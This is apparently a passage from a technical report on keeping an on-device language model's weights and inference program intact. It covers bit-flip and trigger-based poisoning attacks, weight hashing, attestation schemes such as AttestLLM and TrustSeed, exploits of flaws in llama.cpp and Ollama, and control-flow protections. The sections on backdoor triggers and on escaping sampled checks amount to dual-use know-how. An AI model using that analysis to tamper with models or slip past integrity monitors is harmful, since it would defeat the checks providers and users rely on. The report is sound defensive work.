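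In a bit-flip attack, the attacker disturbs the hardware so that a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, without needing permission to write to the model. Flipping three bits in RoBERTa, a language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, cut its accuracy from 94% to 50%, no better than guessing. Flipping one bit in GPT-2 Medium raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 37.7 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴.

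One bit can matter that much because of how computers store fractions. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flip can change an 8-bit integer weight by at most 128 steps, for instance from 3 to −125, so it should harm the provider's model less.

A user might never notice that a model has been poisoned, though they would notice if it produced nonsense. Alsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger. The models then gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appeared, and their accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. Another method needed only 15 examples and changed 2% of GPT-2 XL's weights to make it give the attacker's chosen answer every time the trigger appeared.

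### Hashing the whole model

Hashing all 8 GB would catch all of these alterations, but the time it takes is proportional to the model's size. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing 100 GB on a central processor takes several minutes. If 100 GB takes five minutes, 8 GB takes 24 seconds. That delay is acceptable on a phone once after the download, but not before every answer.

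A hash tree lets the phone check one part of the file at a time. The provider splits the file into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, which it signs. The 8 GB file has about two million blocks, so the tree has 21 levels, and checking one block requires 21 other hashes, or 672 bytes.

The Linux feature fs-verity checks large files piece by piece. The kernel verifies data each time it reads it into memory, so an app can start without hashing the whole file first (*fs-verity*, Linux kernel documentation). By itself, this catches only accidental corruption. To catch deliberate changes, something trustworthy must also compare the file's hash with an approved value. *Optimize fsverity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing* (Biggers, 2025) speeds up these checks on many processors by hashing two blocks at once.

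This would protect the million phones against a corrupted download and malware that can edit the file but does not control the kernel. It would not recheck weights already in memory.

*Sentry* (2025) computes hash trees on a graphics processor, and its SHA-256 version ran 1.1 to 30 times as fast as hashing on a central processor. Spoczynski and Melara also want the processor that runs the model to do the hashing, because an attacker could otherwise change the weights after the central processor has checked them and before the graphics processor uses them. They claim that hashing would take less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That speed would use all of the 1 TB per second of memory bandwidth that they attribute to graphics processors, and phones have far less bandwidth. Their design also will not have hardware attestation until Intel's planned extensions for accelerators arrive.

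### Hashing a random sample

A phone could instead hash a different random 1% of the model in each round. If an attacker has changed one bit, each round has a 99% chance of missing it. To catch it with 99% probability, the phone needs *n* rounds such that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

or about 460 rounds. At one round per day, that takes 15 months. The phone would also hash about 37 GB in total, when hashing the whole model once would have found the bit with certainty after 8 GB. Working through the blocks in a secret order without repeats would cover everything in 100 rounds, which is better but still slow.

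Sampling works much better against large changes. A round that samples 1% of the provider's model checks about 20,000 blocks of 4 KB. If an attacker has altered 2% of all blocks, the chance that the round misses every altered block is 0.98²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁷⁵. Alsharkawy and colleagues reject sampled hashing for language models because one flipped bit can break one. Their objection is a good one where bit flips are the threat, but sampling would have caught their own poisoning attack on GPT-2 XL almost at once.

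Sampled and full hashing share a more serious weakness when the weights are in ordinary memory, because the hash covers only the copy that the checker reads. An attacker who controls Android can give the checker the approved weights while running a different model.

### Fingerprints in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) hides a fingerprint in the model instead of hashing it. The device maker trains the model slightly further, until a secret calculation on about 10% of its weights produces a pattern of bits specific to the device. A TEE repeats the calculation when the model starts and at intervals afterwards, and stops the model if any bit is wrong. Checking once every 100 images added 7.2% to the running time of small image-recognition models (the largest was 277 MB) on a processor with Intel's SGX, and 4.4% on a simulated graphics processor with a TEE.

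The fingerprint covers only 10% of the weights. Chen and colleagues shuffle the blocks in storage, so an attacker who replaces a large part of the model will probably change some marked blocks. But an attacker who flips one random bit has about a 90% chance of missing the marked blocks.

### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models with 1 billion to 15 billion weights. It hides its signature in the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next.

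Before shipping the model, the maker runs 64 sentences through it and saves the input that each layer receives. It then adjusts the weights of each layer *i* so that

*B*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ · *L*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ₋₁),

where *A*ᵢ₋₁ is the saved input, *L*ᵢ is the layer, *P*ᵢ is a secret matrix, and *B*ᵢ is the layer's share of the signature, which averages 20 bits. A penalty on large adjustments preserves the model's quality. The maker adjusts the weights again after rounding them to 4 or 8 bits, because rounding disturbs the signature. In a test on a small model, only 87.5% of layers passed without this second adjustment.

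On the device, a protected virtual machine interrupts the model every 100 tokens:

1. It chooses a few layers at random, for example 4 out of 32.
2. It copies those layers from ordinary memory.
3. It runs each one on a sample of its saved inputs, which it alone can decrypt, and calculates the signature.
4. If any bit is wrong, it raises an alert and resets the device.

The saved inputs let the virtual machine check layer 20 without running the 19 layers before it. Four layers of the provider's model would still take up about 1 GB, twice the 512 MB that Zhang and colleagues gave the virtual machine. AttestLLM therefore copies some layers while it checks others.

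All the marked models passed, and their quality barely changed, with perplexity rising by an average of 0.62% for 4-bit models and 0.07% for 8-bit models. Unmarked models matched between 55.5% and 81.3% of the signature bits, but none of their layers passed. On a development board with an Arm processor, AttestLLM made each token 9.3% slower for 4-bit models and 8.3% slower for 8-bit models, and raised energy use by 7.3% and 7.0%, respectively.

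Zhang and colleagues report that AttestLLM's delay is 62 times smaller than that of running the whole model inside the TEE piece by piece, which slowed token generation by about 470% to 630%. But TZ-LLM, which runs the whole model in TrustZone with the help of an accelerator, slowed the generation of later tokens by less than 5%. AttestLLM's advantage over a well-designed TEE system is therefore much smaller than 62 times, and may not exist for a provider that can use such a system.

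#### The chance of escaping a check

Suppose a model has *N* layers, an attacker has altered *t* of them, and each round checks *k* layers. The virtual machine can choose its *k* layers in C(*N*, *k*) ways, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In C(*N* − *t*, *k*) of those ways, it picks only unaltered layers. After *r* independent rounds, the attacker has escaped every check with probability

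*P* = [C(*N* − *t*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)]ʳ.

A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten rounds. For a model with 36 layers and four checks per round, the formula gives these results:

| Altered layers | Chance of escaping one round | Chance of escaping ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 31% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 9% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 0.7% chance that an attacker who alters four layers goes undetected. The 31% chance for an attacker who alters only one layer is more worrying, because a poisoning attack that changes 2% of a model's weights could fit inside one layer of 36. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take 40 rounds, or 4,000 tokens. Checking eight layers per round instead of four would reduce the 31% to 8%, but the virtual machine would have to copy twice as much.

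The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the virtual machine checks it. Zhang and colleagues altered layers by retraining them on different text, and those layers did fail. However, the team did not test single flipped bits, which may leave all 20 or so signature bits unchanged. If a check detected a small alteration only half the time, an attacker who changed one layer would have a 56% chance of escaping detection over ten rounds.

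#### What AttestLLM trusts

AttestLLM reads the weights from ordinary memory, so it has to make sure the model it checks is the model that runs. It relies on the hypervisor to monitor the memory pages that the operating system assigned to the model, and it assumes that the operating system behaves correctly.

That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a dishonest reseller, the main case Zhang and colleagues consider. A reseller can open the box and swap the model, but verified boot should stop or reveal a modified operating system. The assumption is much weaker when the attacker is an owner who controls the system or malware that has taken over the kernel, since either could give the hypervisor false information about which pages belong to the model.

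AttestLLM also serves the device maker more than the provider of an app. It needs control of the hypervisor and the ability to reset the phone, and it blocks any model the maker has not approved, including ones the user chose. Giving each device its own signature would require a separately trained 8 GB file for each of the million phones, so a provider would probably use one signature for all of them.

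### TrustSeed

TrustSeed lets a distant server check the weights by running the model once. Its designers chose this method because changes to the weights also change the model's final activations and output probabilities. An ordinary test question would not be enough, because an attacker could save the right answers from a clean copy. The server therefore asks the phone to change the model temporarily, in a way that nobody can predict:

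1. The server sends an encrypted random seed and a random token to the phone's TEE.
2. The TEE uses the seed to choose several hundred weights and adds a small change to each.
3. The phone runs the changed model on the token.
4. The TEE hashes the final activations and the output probabilities, signs the hash and sends it to the server.
5. The server makes the same changes to its reference copy, runs it on the same token and compares the hashes.
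6. The TEE reverses the changes.

The TEE adds to the existing weights instead of overwriting them, so if it happens to select a weight that an attacker has altered, the alteration still affects the result.

Alsharkawy and colleagues found that changing 700 weights altered at least 30% of the output bits, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated outputs. Guessing the output is still infeasible because the hash has to match exactly.

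TrustSeed was 7 to 127 times as fast as hashing the whole model. The highest figure comes from GPT-2 XL on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. On two small boards meant for devices, TrustSeed was 7 to 30 times as fast. The speedup on a phone would probably be closer to that range, and a faster hashing method such as *Sentry*'s could reduce TrustSeed's advantage.

#### How often it catches one flipped bit

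Alsharkawy and colleagues tested TrustSeed by flipping the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, 1,000 times for each setting. It detected a single flip about 70% of the time and seven flips 100% of the time. It also detected all of their targeted attacks, including the single flip that broke GPT-2 Medium, because the attacker had chosen the bits that do the most damage. Their abstract's description of TrustSeed as "reliably detecting even single-bit alterations" therefore fits the targeted attacks better than the random flips.

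Four rounds would miss a flip less than 1% of the time if each round had an independent 30% chance of missing it, but the misses may not be independent. A language model has a vocabulary table with one row of weights for each token, and a test on a single token uses only one row for its input. In the base version of RoBERTa, this table holds about 31% of the weights, which may explain many of that model's misses. A change to a rare word's row could therefore go undetected for thousands of rounds. The provider could catch such changes by hashing the table separately, which would mean hashing about 0.5 GB more in a model like Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

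The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 XL, the largest, dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the provider's model.

An attacker who controls Android may also be able to pass the test with an altered model, because the changed weights are in ordinary memory while the test runs. If the attacker could find the changes and copy them into a clean model quickly enough, the clean model would produce the right answer. Alsharkawy and colleagues expect this to take so long that the server would notice the delay, but they do not report measuring how long it takes. A server that checks phones over mobile networks would have to allow for delays unrelated to an attack.

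### Must both sides compute identical results?

TrustSeed compares hashes, so the phone and the server must produce numbers that match to the last bit. Alsharkawy and colleagues assume they will, since the same weights and input mathematically always give the same result. However, computers round fractions, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and one different bit produces an unrelated hash.

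*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that none of the common ways of running models that it tested was reproducible. Results from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, varied with the number of inputs in a batch on central processors and on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors. Results from ONNX Runtime, another common program for running models, varied between processor types. Results also varied with 8-bit numbers when the software chose their scale from the data, because the result for one input then depended on the others in its batch.

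TrustSeed's tests do not cover a phone and a server with different processors. A provider could run its reference copy on the same chip and software as each phone, but if the million phones come in 200 combinations of chip and software, it would need 200 reference setups, and each system update may add another. *Signed but Steerable* recommends either integer-only arithmetic or fixed software on fixed hardware. Integer-only arithmetic would suit the provider's 8-bit weights, but the software would also have to use integers for every intermediate value.

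Alternatively, the server could accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) verifies floating-point models this way, and fixes the tolerances in advance so that nobody can loosen them during a dispute. The phone would then have to send the activations themselves, since nearly equal numbers have completely different hashes. An attacker's alteration would also pass if its effects stayed within the tolerance.

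### Proving that one answer came from the right model

Verifiable inference checks an individual answer by proving which model produced it. Cryptography can prove this without trusted hardware, but according to *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), the overhead is far too high for large language models. Most practical designs use a trusted execution environment (TEE).

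*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for microcontrollers, the cheap chips in sensors and appliances. The chip's secure state first checks the hash of the inference code and the public part of the model, decrypts the private part, and locks all of it against other software. For each request, it switches off interrupts so that nothing else can run, lets the inference code read the sensor and calculate an answer, and locks the memory again. It then signs a statement that covers the code, the model's identifier, a counter and the answer. A verifier can therefore check that the expected code and model produced an answer about a camera image without seeing the image.

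VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to an inference that took 1,161 milliseconds. Signing the statement took another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time, although any design that signs its answers would have a similar delay. VECODI put 1,523 lines of code in the secure state. Including the inference software would have raised that to 34,865.

This experiment used a 76 KB image classifier. The provider's model is about 100,000 times as large, and a phone cannot switch off interrupts for the many seconds a long answer takes. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks such as fault injection, so VECODI's proof does not rule out bit flips caused that way. The closest equivalent on a phone would be a protected virtual machine that checks the weights, runs the model and signs the answer.

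### Matching the check to the attacker

The provider can guard against damaged downloads and ordinary malware by signing a hash tree of the model's weights and having the phone check each block when reading it. This takes little compute, covers every weight, and does not depend on reproducible arithmetic.

Hashing the full model file the first time the app starts would also detect whether a reseller had swapped the provider's file on an otherwise intact phone. A phone maker has more reason to use AttestLLM, because it checks the model while the model runs and can block unapproved models even if they are not presented as the provider's.

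If the attacker controls Android, the provider should keep the weights in memory that Android cannot write to, hash them there as they load, and include the hash in the phone's attestation evidence. A provider that already uses a protected virtual machine or a realm to keep its weights secret only needs to add the hashing. These protections matter most against malware, since an owner who alters the model on their own phone mainly affects themselves, unless they want to remove its safety training.

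Isolation from Android does not prevent hardware faults, so the provider may still want to repeat the check. TrustSeed would suit a company with the same device in all of its shops, because one reference machine can reproduce every result. For a million phones of many kinds, rehashing the whole model while each phone charges overnight would be slower but much simpler. It would always detect even a single flipped bit, provided the bit is still flipped when the hash runs.

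## Protecting the inference program from being hijacked

A phone can load the approved weights into the approved program and still follow an attacker's instructions. The inference program, which reads the model file and does the model's arithmetic, is usually written in C or C++. These languages let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who can trigger such a mistake, called a memory error, may be able to choose what the program does next.

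### How an unmodified program runs the wrong code

When one function calls another, the program stores a return address, the place to continue afterwards. It also stores function pointers, the addresses of functions it will call later, such as the matrix routine that suits the phone's processor. Suppose a function reserves 32 bytes for a name and then copies in a 48-byte name from a model file. The last 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If they overwrite a return address, the program continues at a place that the file's author chose.

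Phones normally stop a program from executing memory that it can also write to, so an attacker can't just supply new instructions. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker instead makes the program jump between fragments of its own code in an order its developers never intended.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) point out in *C-FLAT* that a code-reuse attack does not change the program's code, so the code's hash stays the same and attestation succeeds. Suppose the provider's model runs in a protected virtual machine that holds its 8 GB of decrypted weights. An attacker who hijacked the inference program could read all the weights, and the phone would still produce correct evidence about its boot state and software.

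### Flaws in local inference software

Model files are a natural route for attacking the inference program, because they contain more than weights. A GGUF file, for example, also describes the model, including its number of layers. The inference program uses such numbers to decide how much memory to reserve and where to write, so a false number can cause a memory error. Several such flaws have affected llama.cpp, a widely used open-source C/C++ program for running language models, and Ollama, a popular tool that builds on it.

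*Ollama Remote Code Execution*, by Gerste of the code-analysis company Sonar, describes a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.7.0, which came out in May 2025. The code did not check that every layer number listed in a model file was smaller than the total number of layers. A file that broke this rule could change memory outside the intended list, including a function pointer that the program used later. Gerste used the flaw to take control of a test build. His demonstration did not work on Ollama's official builds, which load the program at an unpredictable address. He thinks an attacker could get around that, but he did not try. Ollama's developers had already removed the flaw two days before he reported it, by rewriting that part in Go, a language that normally checks such accesses.

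Other flaws came from numbers that were too large for the variable holding them. In an 8-bit variable, 250 + 10 gives 4. A program that calculates a size this way may reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such an error in llama.cpp's file reader. The fix missed some cases. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, a later flaw in the same code let an attacker use a model file to write at least 528 bytes of their choosing past the end of a buffer. Another flaw could make the program calculate a size of 4 MB for data that needed exabytes, and GCVE (2026) lists running the attacker's code as a possible result. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in May 2026 and noted that other local tools, such as LM Studio, use the same file format.

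Some memory errors leak data without diverting the program's execution. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory without logging in. Cyera, a security company, estimates that about 300,000 such servers were exposed to the internet. The leaked memory could include secret keys and other users' conversations, according to the flaw's GCVE (2026) entry. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a similar problem in the part of Ollama that converts models to lower precision. That code relied on a file's stated number of values without verifying it, and used a feature of Go that bypasses the language's usual checks. Rewriting a program in a safer language therefore helps only where programmers don't bypass its checks.

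The provider can protect its own model file by having the phone verify the signature before the inference program reads any of the file. But the inference program reads other data too. For example, llama.cpp can save the intermediate values of a conversation and restore them later. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629*, an error in the restoring code let anyone with write access to the folder of saved conversations corrupt the model's weights in memory or overwrite a function pointer. Malware on a phone might have that access even if it could not change the signed model.

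### Which jumps the design allows

A control-flow graph maps every jump that a program's design allows. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor normally executes from start to finish. Each edge is an allowed move from one block to another. Forward edges are calls and jumps, and backward edges are returns from a function to its caller.

An attacker can divert only some of the program's control transfers. The destination of a direct call is written into the program's code, which the attacker can't modify. Indirect calls, indirect jumps and returns take their destinations from memory or a processor register, so a memory error can change them. Control-flow integrity checks these destinations while the program runs.

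A coarse control-flow policy might let an indirect call go to the start of any function, while a fine policy allows only the functions that this particular call could legitimately reach. If an inference program has 20,000 functions and one indirect call chooses between three versions of a matrix routine, the coarse policy leaves an attacker 20,000 destinations for that call and the fine policy leaves three. However, a fine policy needs an accurate control-flow graph, and automatic analysis can't always work out which functions a pointer might refer to. When it can't, the developer has to allow some extra destinations or risk crashing the program during normal use.

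A control-flow graph is not enough to protect function returns. If 40 places in the program call the same function, the graph allows the function to return to any of them, but only the place that made the current call is correct. A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second, protected copy of each return address. If the two copies differ when the function returns, the program stops.

### Protection in current processors

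Arm and Intel have built parts of control-flow integrity into their processors, and compilers can produce programs that use them.

Pointer authentication, on Arm processors, adds a short signature to an address before the program stores it and checks the signature before the program uses the address. The signature depends on a secret key that the program cannot read, so an attacker who overwrites the address has to guess the new signature, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. The signature has to fit into the unused bits of the address. On Linux it has 55 − *v* bits, where *v* is the size of the program's address space in bits. A guess succeeds one time in 128 with 48-bit addresses, which leave 7 bits for the signature, and one time in 65,536 with 39-bit addresses, which leave 16. An app that restarts automatically after each crash gives the attacker more guesses.

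Arm's branch target identification and a similar Intel feature reject an indirect jump unless it lands on an instruction that the compiler marked as a valid destination. The policy is coarse because the marks do not identify which calls may use them. Intel's version is part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology, which also includes a shadow stack that ordinary instructions can't overwrite.

Memory tagging can detect the memory error itself. The processor attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and checks that any pointer used to access them carries the matching tag. If the program runs past the end of a buffer into memory with a different tag, the processor reports an error. There are only 16 possible tags, so two random tags match one time in 16. Tagging can also catch out-of-bounds reads, which control-flow integrity does not. The tags add about 3% to the memory they cover,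 or 250 MB for the provider's 8 GB of weights, though the program could leave the weights untagged and protect only its other data.

If the processor lacks these features, the compiler can insert software checks instead. Android has shipped media-processing code with such checks since version 8.1.

*ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual slowdown from control-flow integrity on a device at 5% or less. An inference program should slow down less than most programs because it spends most of its time multiplying matrices, with few jumps to check. Suppose the program makes 100 indirect calls in each of the model's 32 layers for every token, and each check takes 10 nanoseconds. The checks would add 32 microseconds to a token that takes perhaps 100 milliseconds to generate, or about 0.03%.

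### Reporting the path instead of enforcing it

Control-flow integrity stops the program when a jump breaks the rules. Control-flow attestation instead records the path the program took and sends a signed report to a verifier, which decides how to respond. As *HPCCFA* (2026) explains, attestation does not prevent the violation.

Attestation has a serious drawback for a provider trying to keep its weights secret, because an attacker could copy them before the verifier reads the report. Enforcement acts immediately; for example, *Poster* (Jakkamsetti, Searles and colleagues, 2023) proposes a microcontroller design that resets the device as soon as it detects an invalid jump. Attestation, however, gives a distant party evidence of what the program did. It can also expose some attacks that use only allowed jumps, because the verifier can notice a path that is allowed but wrong in context.

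#### C-FLAT's running hash

C-FLAT was the first control-flow attestation system. It combines the path into a single hash, much as a TPM does with boot measurements. A measurement engine in the TEE updates the hash each time the program leaves a block:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ₚᵣₑᵥ, *N*ᵢ),

where *h*ₚᵣₑᵥ is the previous value, or 0 at the start, and *N*ᵢ identifies the block. At the end, the engine signs the result together with the verifier's nonce.

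Consider a model loader with five blocks:

- *N*₁ reads the number of layers.
- *N*₂ checks whether any layers remain, and continues to *N*₃ if they do and to *N*₄ if they don't.
- *N*₃ loads one layer and goes back to *N*₂.
- *N*₄ checks the size of the loaded model.
- *N*₅ starts the model.

To keep the numbers small, let H(*h*, *N*ᵢ) be the last two digits of 7*h* + *i*. A one-layer model follows the path *N*₁, *N*₂, *N*₃, *N*₂, *N*₄, *N*₅, which gives the values 1, 9, 66, 64, 52 and 69. A two-layer model goes around the loop once more and ends at 24, so the verifier would need a separate approved value for each number of layers. With two valid ways to load each layer, a 32-layer model could follow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, valid paths.

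C-FLAT avoids this by treating the loop as a separate small program:

1. *N*₁ gives 1, and the engine saves this value when the program reaches the loop.
2. For each pass through the loop, the engine starts again from 0. *N*₂ gives 2 and *N*₃ gives 17, so the engine records another pass with the value 17.
3. When the loop ends, the engine goes back to the saved 1. *N*₂ gives 9, *N*₄ gives 67, and *N*₅ gives 74.
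4. The report contains 74, the entry "17, 32 times", and the saved value 1, which shows at what stage the program entered the loop.

A 40-layer model also ends at 74, and only the count changes. Suppose a malformed layer makes *N*₃ jump straight to *N*₅, skipping the size check in *N*₄. The calculation then leaves out *N*₄, so the report does not match the approved one. In this toy version, two different paths could end with the same number by chance. C-FLAT uses the cryptographic hash function BLAKE2, which makes that practically impossible.

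The loop count also reveals some attacks that corrupt data. If an attacker changes the number of layers in memory from 32 to 31, every jump is still legal, but the report shows "17, 31 times". A verifier that has the correct layer count can reject the report.

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 running the control program of a syringe pump. C-FLAT detected three attacks, including one that changed the amount of liquid dispensed by corrupting a variable. Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre, which takes an hour at a typical medical rate, so the delay is 0.03%. The pump program had 13,000 instructions, and a second program, which controlled the temperature of a soldering iron, had 70,000.

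### Longer programs

C-FLAT enters the TEE at every jump, and Abera and colleagues cite a figure of about 5 microseconds for each switch on one common Arm processor. That is impractical for software that does a lot of computing. One video encoder in the ReCFA tests made 2.06 billion calls, returns and indirect jumps in 28 seconds. At 5 microseconds each, the switches alone would take almost three hours.

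The list of approved hashes also becomes too long. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), verifiers can't feasibly reconstruct the path from a single hash once a program makes many jumps, so most recent systems send the full log.

#### OAT

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) combines a short log with a hash. It logs one bit for each conditional branch, to show whether the program took it, and the destination address of each indirect call or jump. Returns are too frequent to log, so it combines them into a hash. The verifier follows the log through the control-flow graph and keeps track of where each function should return. It then calculates the hash that those returns should have produced and compares it with the one in the report. Because the log identifies the path, the verifier does not need a list of approved hashes.

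OAT used 69 bytes to describe one operation of a syringe pump, compared with 42,941 bytes for a log that included returns. On average, its logs were about 2% the size of full ones. The five test programs, all for small embedded devices, ran 2.7% slower on average with OAT. However, each operation lasted 2.5 to 10 seconds and involved at most a few thousand recorded events, and OAT supports only single-threaded programs.

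#### ReCFA

ReCFA works on larger programs and does not need their source code. It leaves out calls that the verifier can infer from the events around them, keeps only one copy of each path through a loop, and then compresses the result. The verifier uses a shadow stack to check the returns. In tests on C programs from the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmark, ReCFA reduced the number of recorded events by 93.2%, but the programs ran 42.3% slower on average. The compiler GCC slowed the most, taking 4.6 times as long and producing about 17 MB of compressed data from a run that normally takes 1.5 seconds.

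ReCFA keeps only one copy of each path, so its log also omits how many times a loop ran, which C-FLAT reports. A loader that handled 31 layers instead of 32 could produce the same log, since every pass through the loop follows the same path.

ReCFA sent the verifier an average of 283 KB per second. If each of the provider's million phones ran the assistant for one minute a day at that rate, the provider would receive 17 TB of logs daily. That is much less than the 8 petabytes it takes to distribute the model, but the provider would also have to check all the logs.

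#### Interruptions and missing reports

Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes (2023) found that attackers could use interruptions to evade earlier systems. A processor often pauses a program to handle an event such as a timer signal, and then resumes it. If the code that handles the event has a flaw, an attacker can change where the program resumes and so skip instructions in the middle of a block. The log looks normal because the program still reaches the points where it records its progress. In *ISC-FLAT*, software in the TEE saves the program's state at each interruption and verifies that the program resumes in the right place. This added very little overhead to existing methods on a microcontroller. The provider could not ignore this problem on a phone, because the operating system interrupts apps constantly.

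A hijacked device might also fail to send its report. Some newer designs therefore interrupt the program to send the log when storage fills up, a time limit expires or the program finishes.

### Language-model runtimes

Nobody appears to have published a test of control-flow attestation on a program that runs language models. In the closest study, researchers from Nvidia and two universities attested eight image-processing models on a small computer with an Nvidia graphics processor (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *WarpGuard*).

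Graphics processors make the task harder because they run thousands of threads at once. Nvidia's processors group threads into sets of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard records one entry for each set. It also records which program the main processor launched on the graphics processor, and from where. Without this record, an attacker could launch a genuine program at the wrong moment and each processor's own log would still look correct.

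Recording every block made the models 15.5 to 120 times slower, while recording only function entries made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. If the provider's model normally generated 10 tokens per second, it would generate about 1.4 to 5.3 with the second method. Most of the delay came from the tools that insert the recording code while the program runs. The prototype collects the main processor's log but does not check it, and a person has to inspect the list of launches. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that built-in tracing hardware can record a main processor's path with less than 5% overhead, but that Nvidia's graphics processors have no public equivalent.

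Control-flow attestation is difficult for an inference program because the program runs many threads, uses an accelerator and serves a user who notices every delay. Size alone is not the obstacle, since ReCFA handled GCC, which has more than 48,000 direct calls. A detailed report might also invade the user's privacy. The program repeats a loop for each token, so the loop counts could reveal the length of every prompt and reply.

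Control-flow integrity on the device is the better choice for the million phones because it costs much less and acts before an attacker can copy anything.

### Attacks that stay on the allowed path

Some attacks never make an invalid jump. For example, if the inference program uses a pointer to find the reply it should display, an attacker who changes the pointer could make the program display a secret key while following the same path. Abera and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope, as does ReCFA. The flaw in llama.cpp's saved conversations could allow both kinds of attack, because the same error could overwrite either a function pointer or the weights. Control-flow integrity could stop only the attack on the function pointer.

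OAT also protects selected variables. When the program stores one, the TEE keeps a copy, and when the program reads it again, the TEE checks the value against the copy. This would suit a few important values in the provider's program, such as the number of layers, but not the weights. Sun and colleagues measured about 2 microseconds for each comparison, so checking 8 billion weights once would take about four and a half hours.

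Hashing is the practical way to protect the weights. Altered weights change the numbers the program multiplies but hardly affect its execution path, so even a perfect record of that path could not reveal the change. TrustSeed can detect altered weights because it checks the model's output instead.

The table compares the protections, assuming that the control-flow integrity policy is fine and that the program's data has memory tags.

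| Attack | Control-flow integrity | Control-flow attestation | Memory tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory error diverts a return to the wrong place | Stops it | Reports it afterwards | Often stops the memory error |
| A memory error changes a variable, so the program takes a valid but wrong branch | Misses it | Can reveal it, if the verifier knows which path to expect | Often stops the memory error |
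| The program reads past the end of a buffer and leaks data | Misses it | Usually misses it | Often stops it |
| Someone replaces the weights file before the program loads it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

All of these protections also depend on the software beneath the inference program. ReCFA relies on the operating system's kernel, and WarpGuard relies on the operating system and the graphics drivers. An owner who controls Android does not need to hijack an ordinary app, because Android can read the app's memory directly. Control-flow integrity helps the provider most when the program runs in a protected virtual machine, because an attacker who controls Android then has to get in through the data the virtual machine accepts, such as prompts and saved conversations.

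### What the provider and the user gain

The provider can compile its inference program with these protections and accept only phones whose evidence contains the hash of that build. The provider then knows the phone loaded the hardened program, without needing a report of every jump. For an ordinary Android app, the provider must rely on the app's version and signing certificate instead.

However, the hash does not prove that the protections are working. Older Arm processors ignore the usual instructions for pointer authentication and branch target identification, so the same build can have the same hash on two phones but be protected on only one. The provider needs to know which processor each phone has, or add software checks that work on every phone.

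Hardening the runtime helps users most if they open model files from strangers, as many users of Ollama and LM Studio do. A provider's signature doesn't protect them from files the provider didn't make. On a hardened runtime, a hostile file is more likely to cause a crash, which may lose the user's conversation, than to give the file's author control of the program.

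## Checking the device and the model file for malware

Malware detection can help with two problems that hardening the inference program does not solve. The phone may already have malicious apps on it, and some model formats let a file's author include code that the loading software runs by design. The provider can check a phone for malware before sending the model, and the user can check a model file from the provider or a public repository.

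### How scanners recognise malware

The oldest method is to compare files with known malware. The scanner keeps a list of signatures, which are hashes or byte sequences taken from malicious files and are unrelated to digital signatures. Matching is fast and causes few false alarms, but somebody has to find and analyse the malware first.

In an Android campaign reported in January 2026, attackers stored their malware on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models, and generated a new variant about every 15 minutes (Dan, 2026, *O platformă pentru AI, folosită pentru distribuirea a mii de programe malițioase*). Hugging Face checks uploads with the antivirus program ClamAV, but the variants got past it. A scanner that relied on file hashes would need about 96 new hashes a day for this campaign alone.

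Heuristics are rules that flag suspicious features, such as a torch app asking for permission to control the screen. They can catch new malware, but some legitimate programs have the same features.

Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does when it runs. A program that reads a password file and immediately connects to an unfamiliar server is probably stealing passwords, though either action alone may be harmless. Repackaging the malware does not change this behaviour. However, the monitor can miss malware that waits for a particular date or input, and on a user's own phone the alert may come after the theft.

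### Health signals from phones and PCs

Play Integrity offers optional signals about the apps on a phone, in addition to its verdicts on the phone's boot state and patches. One gives the result from Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner. Google lists six possible values for this signal and suggests responses to most of them.

| Value | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| NO_ISSUES | Play Protect is on and found no problem apps | None |
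| NO_DATA | Play Protect is on but has not scanned yet | Ask the user to run a scan |
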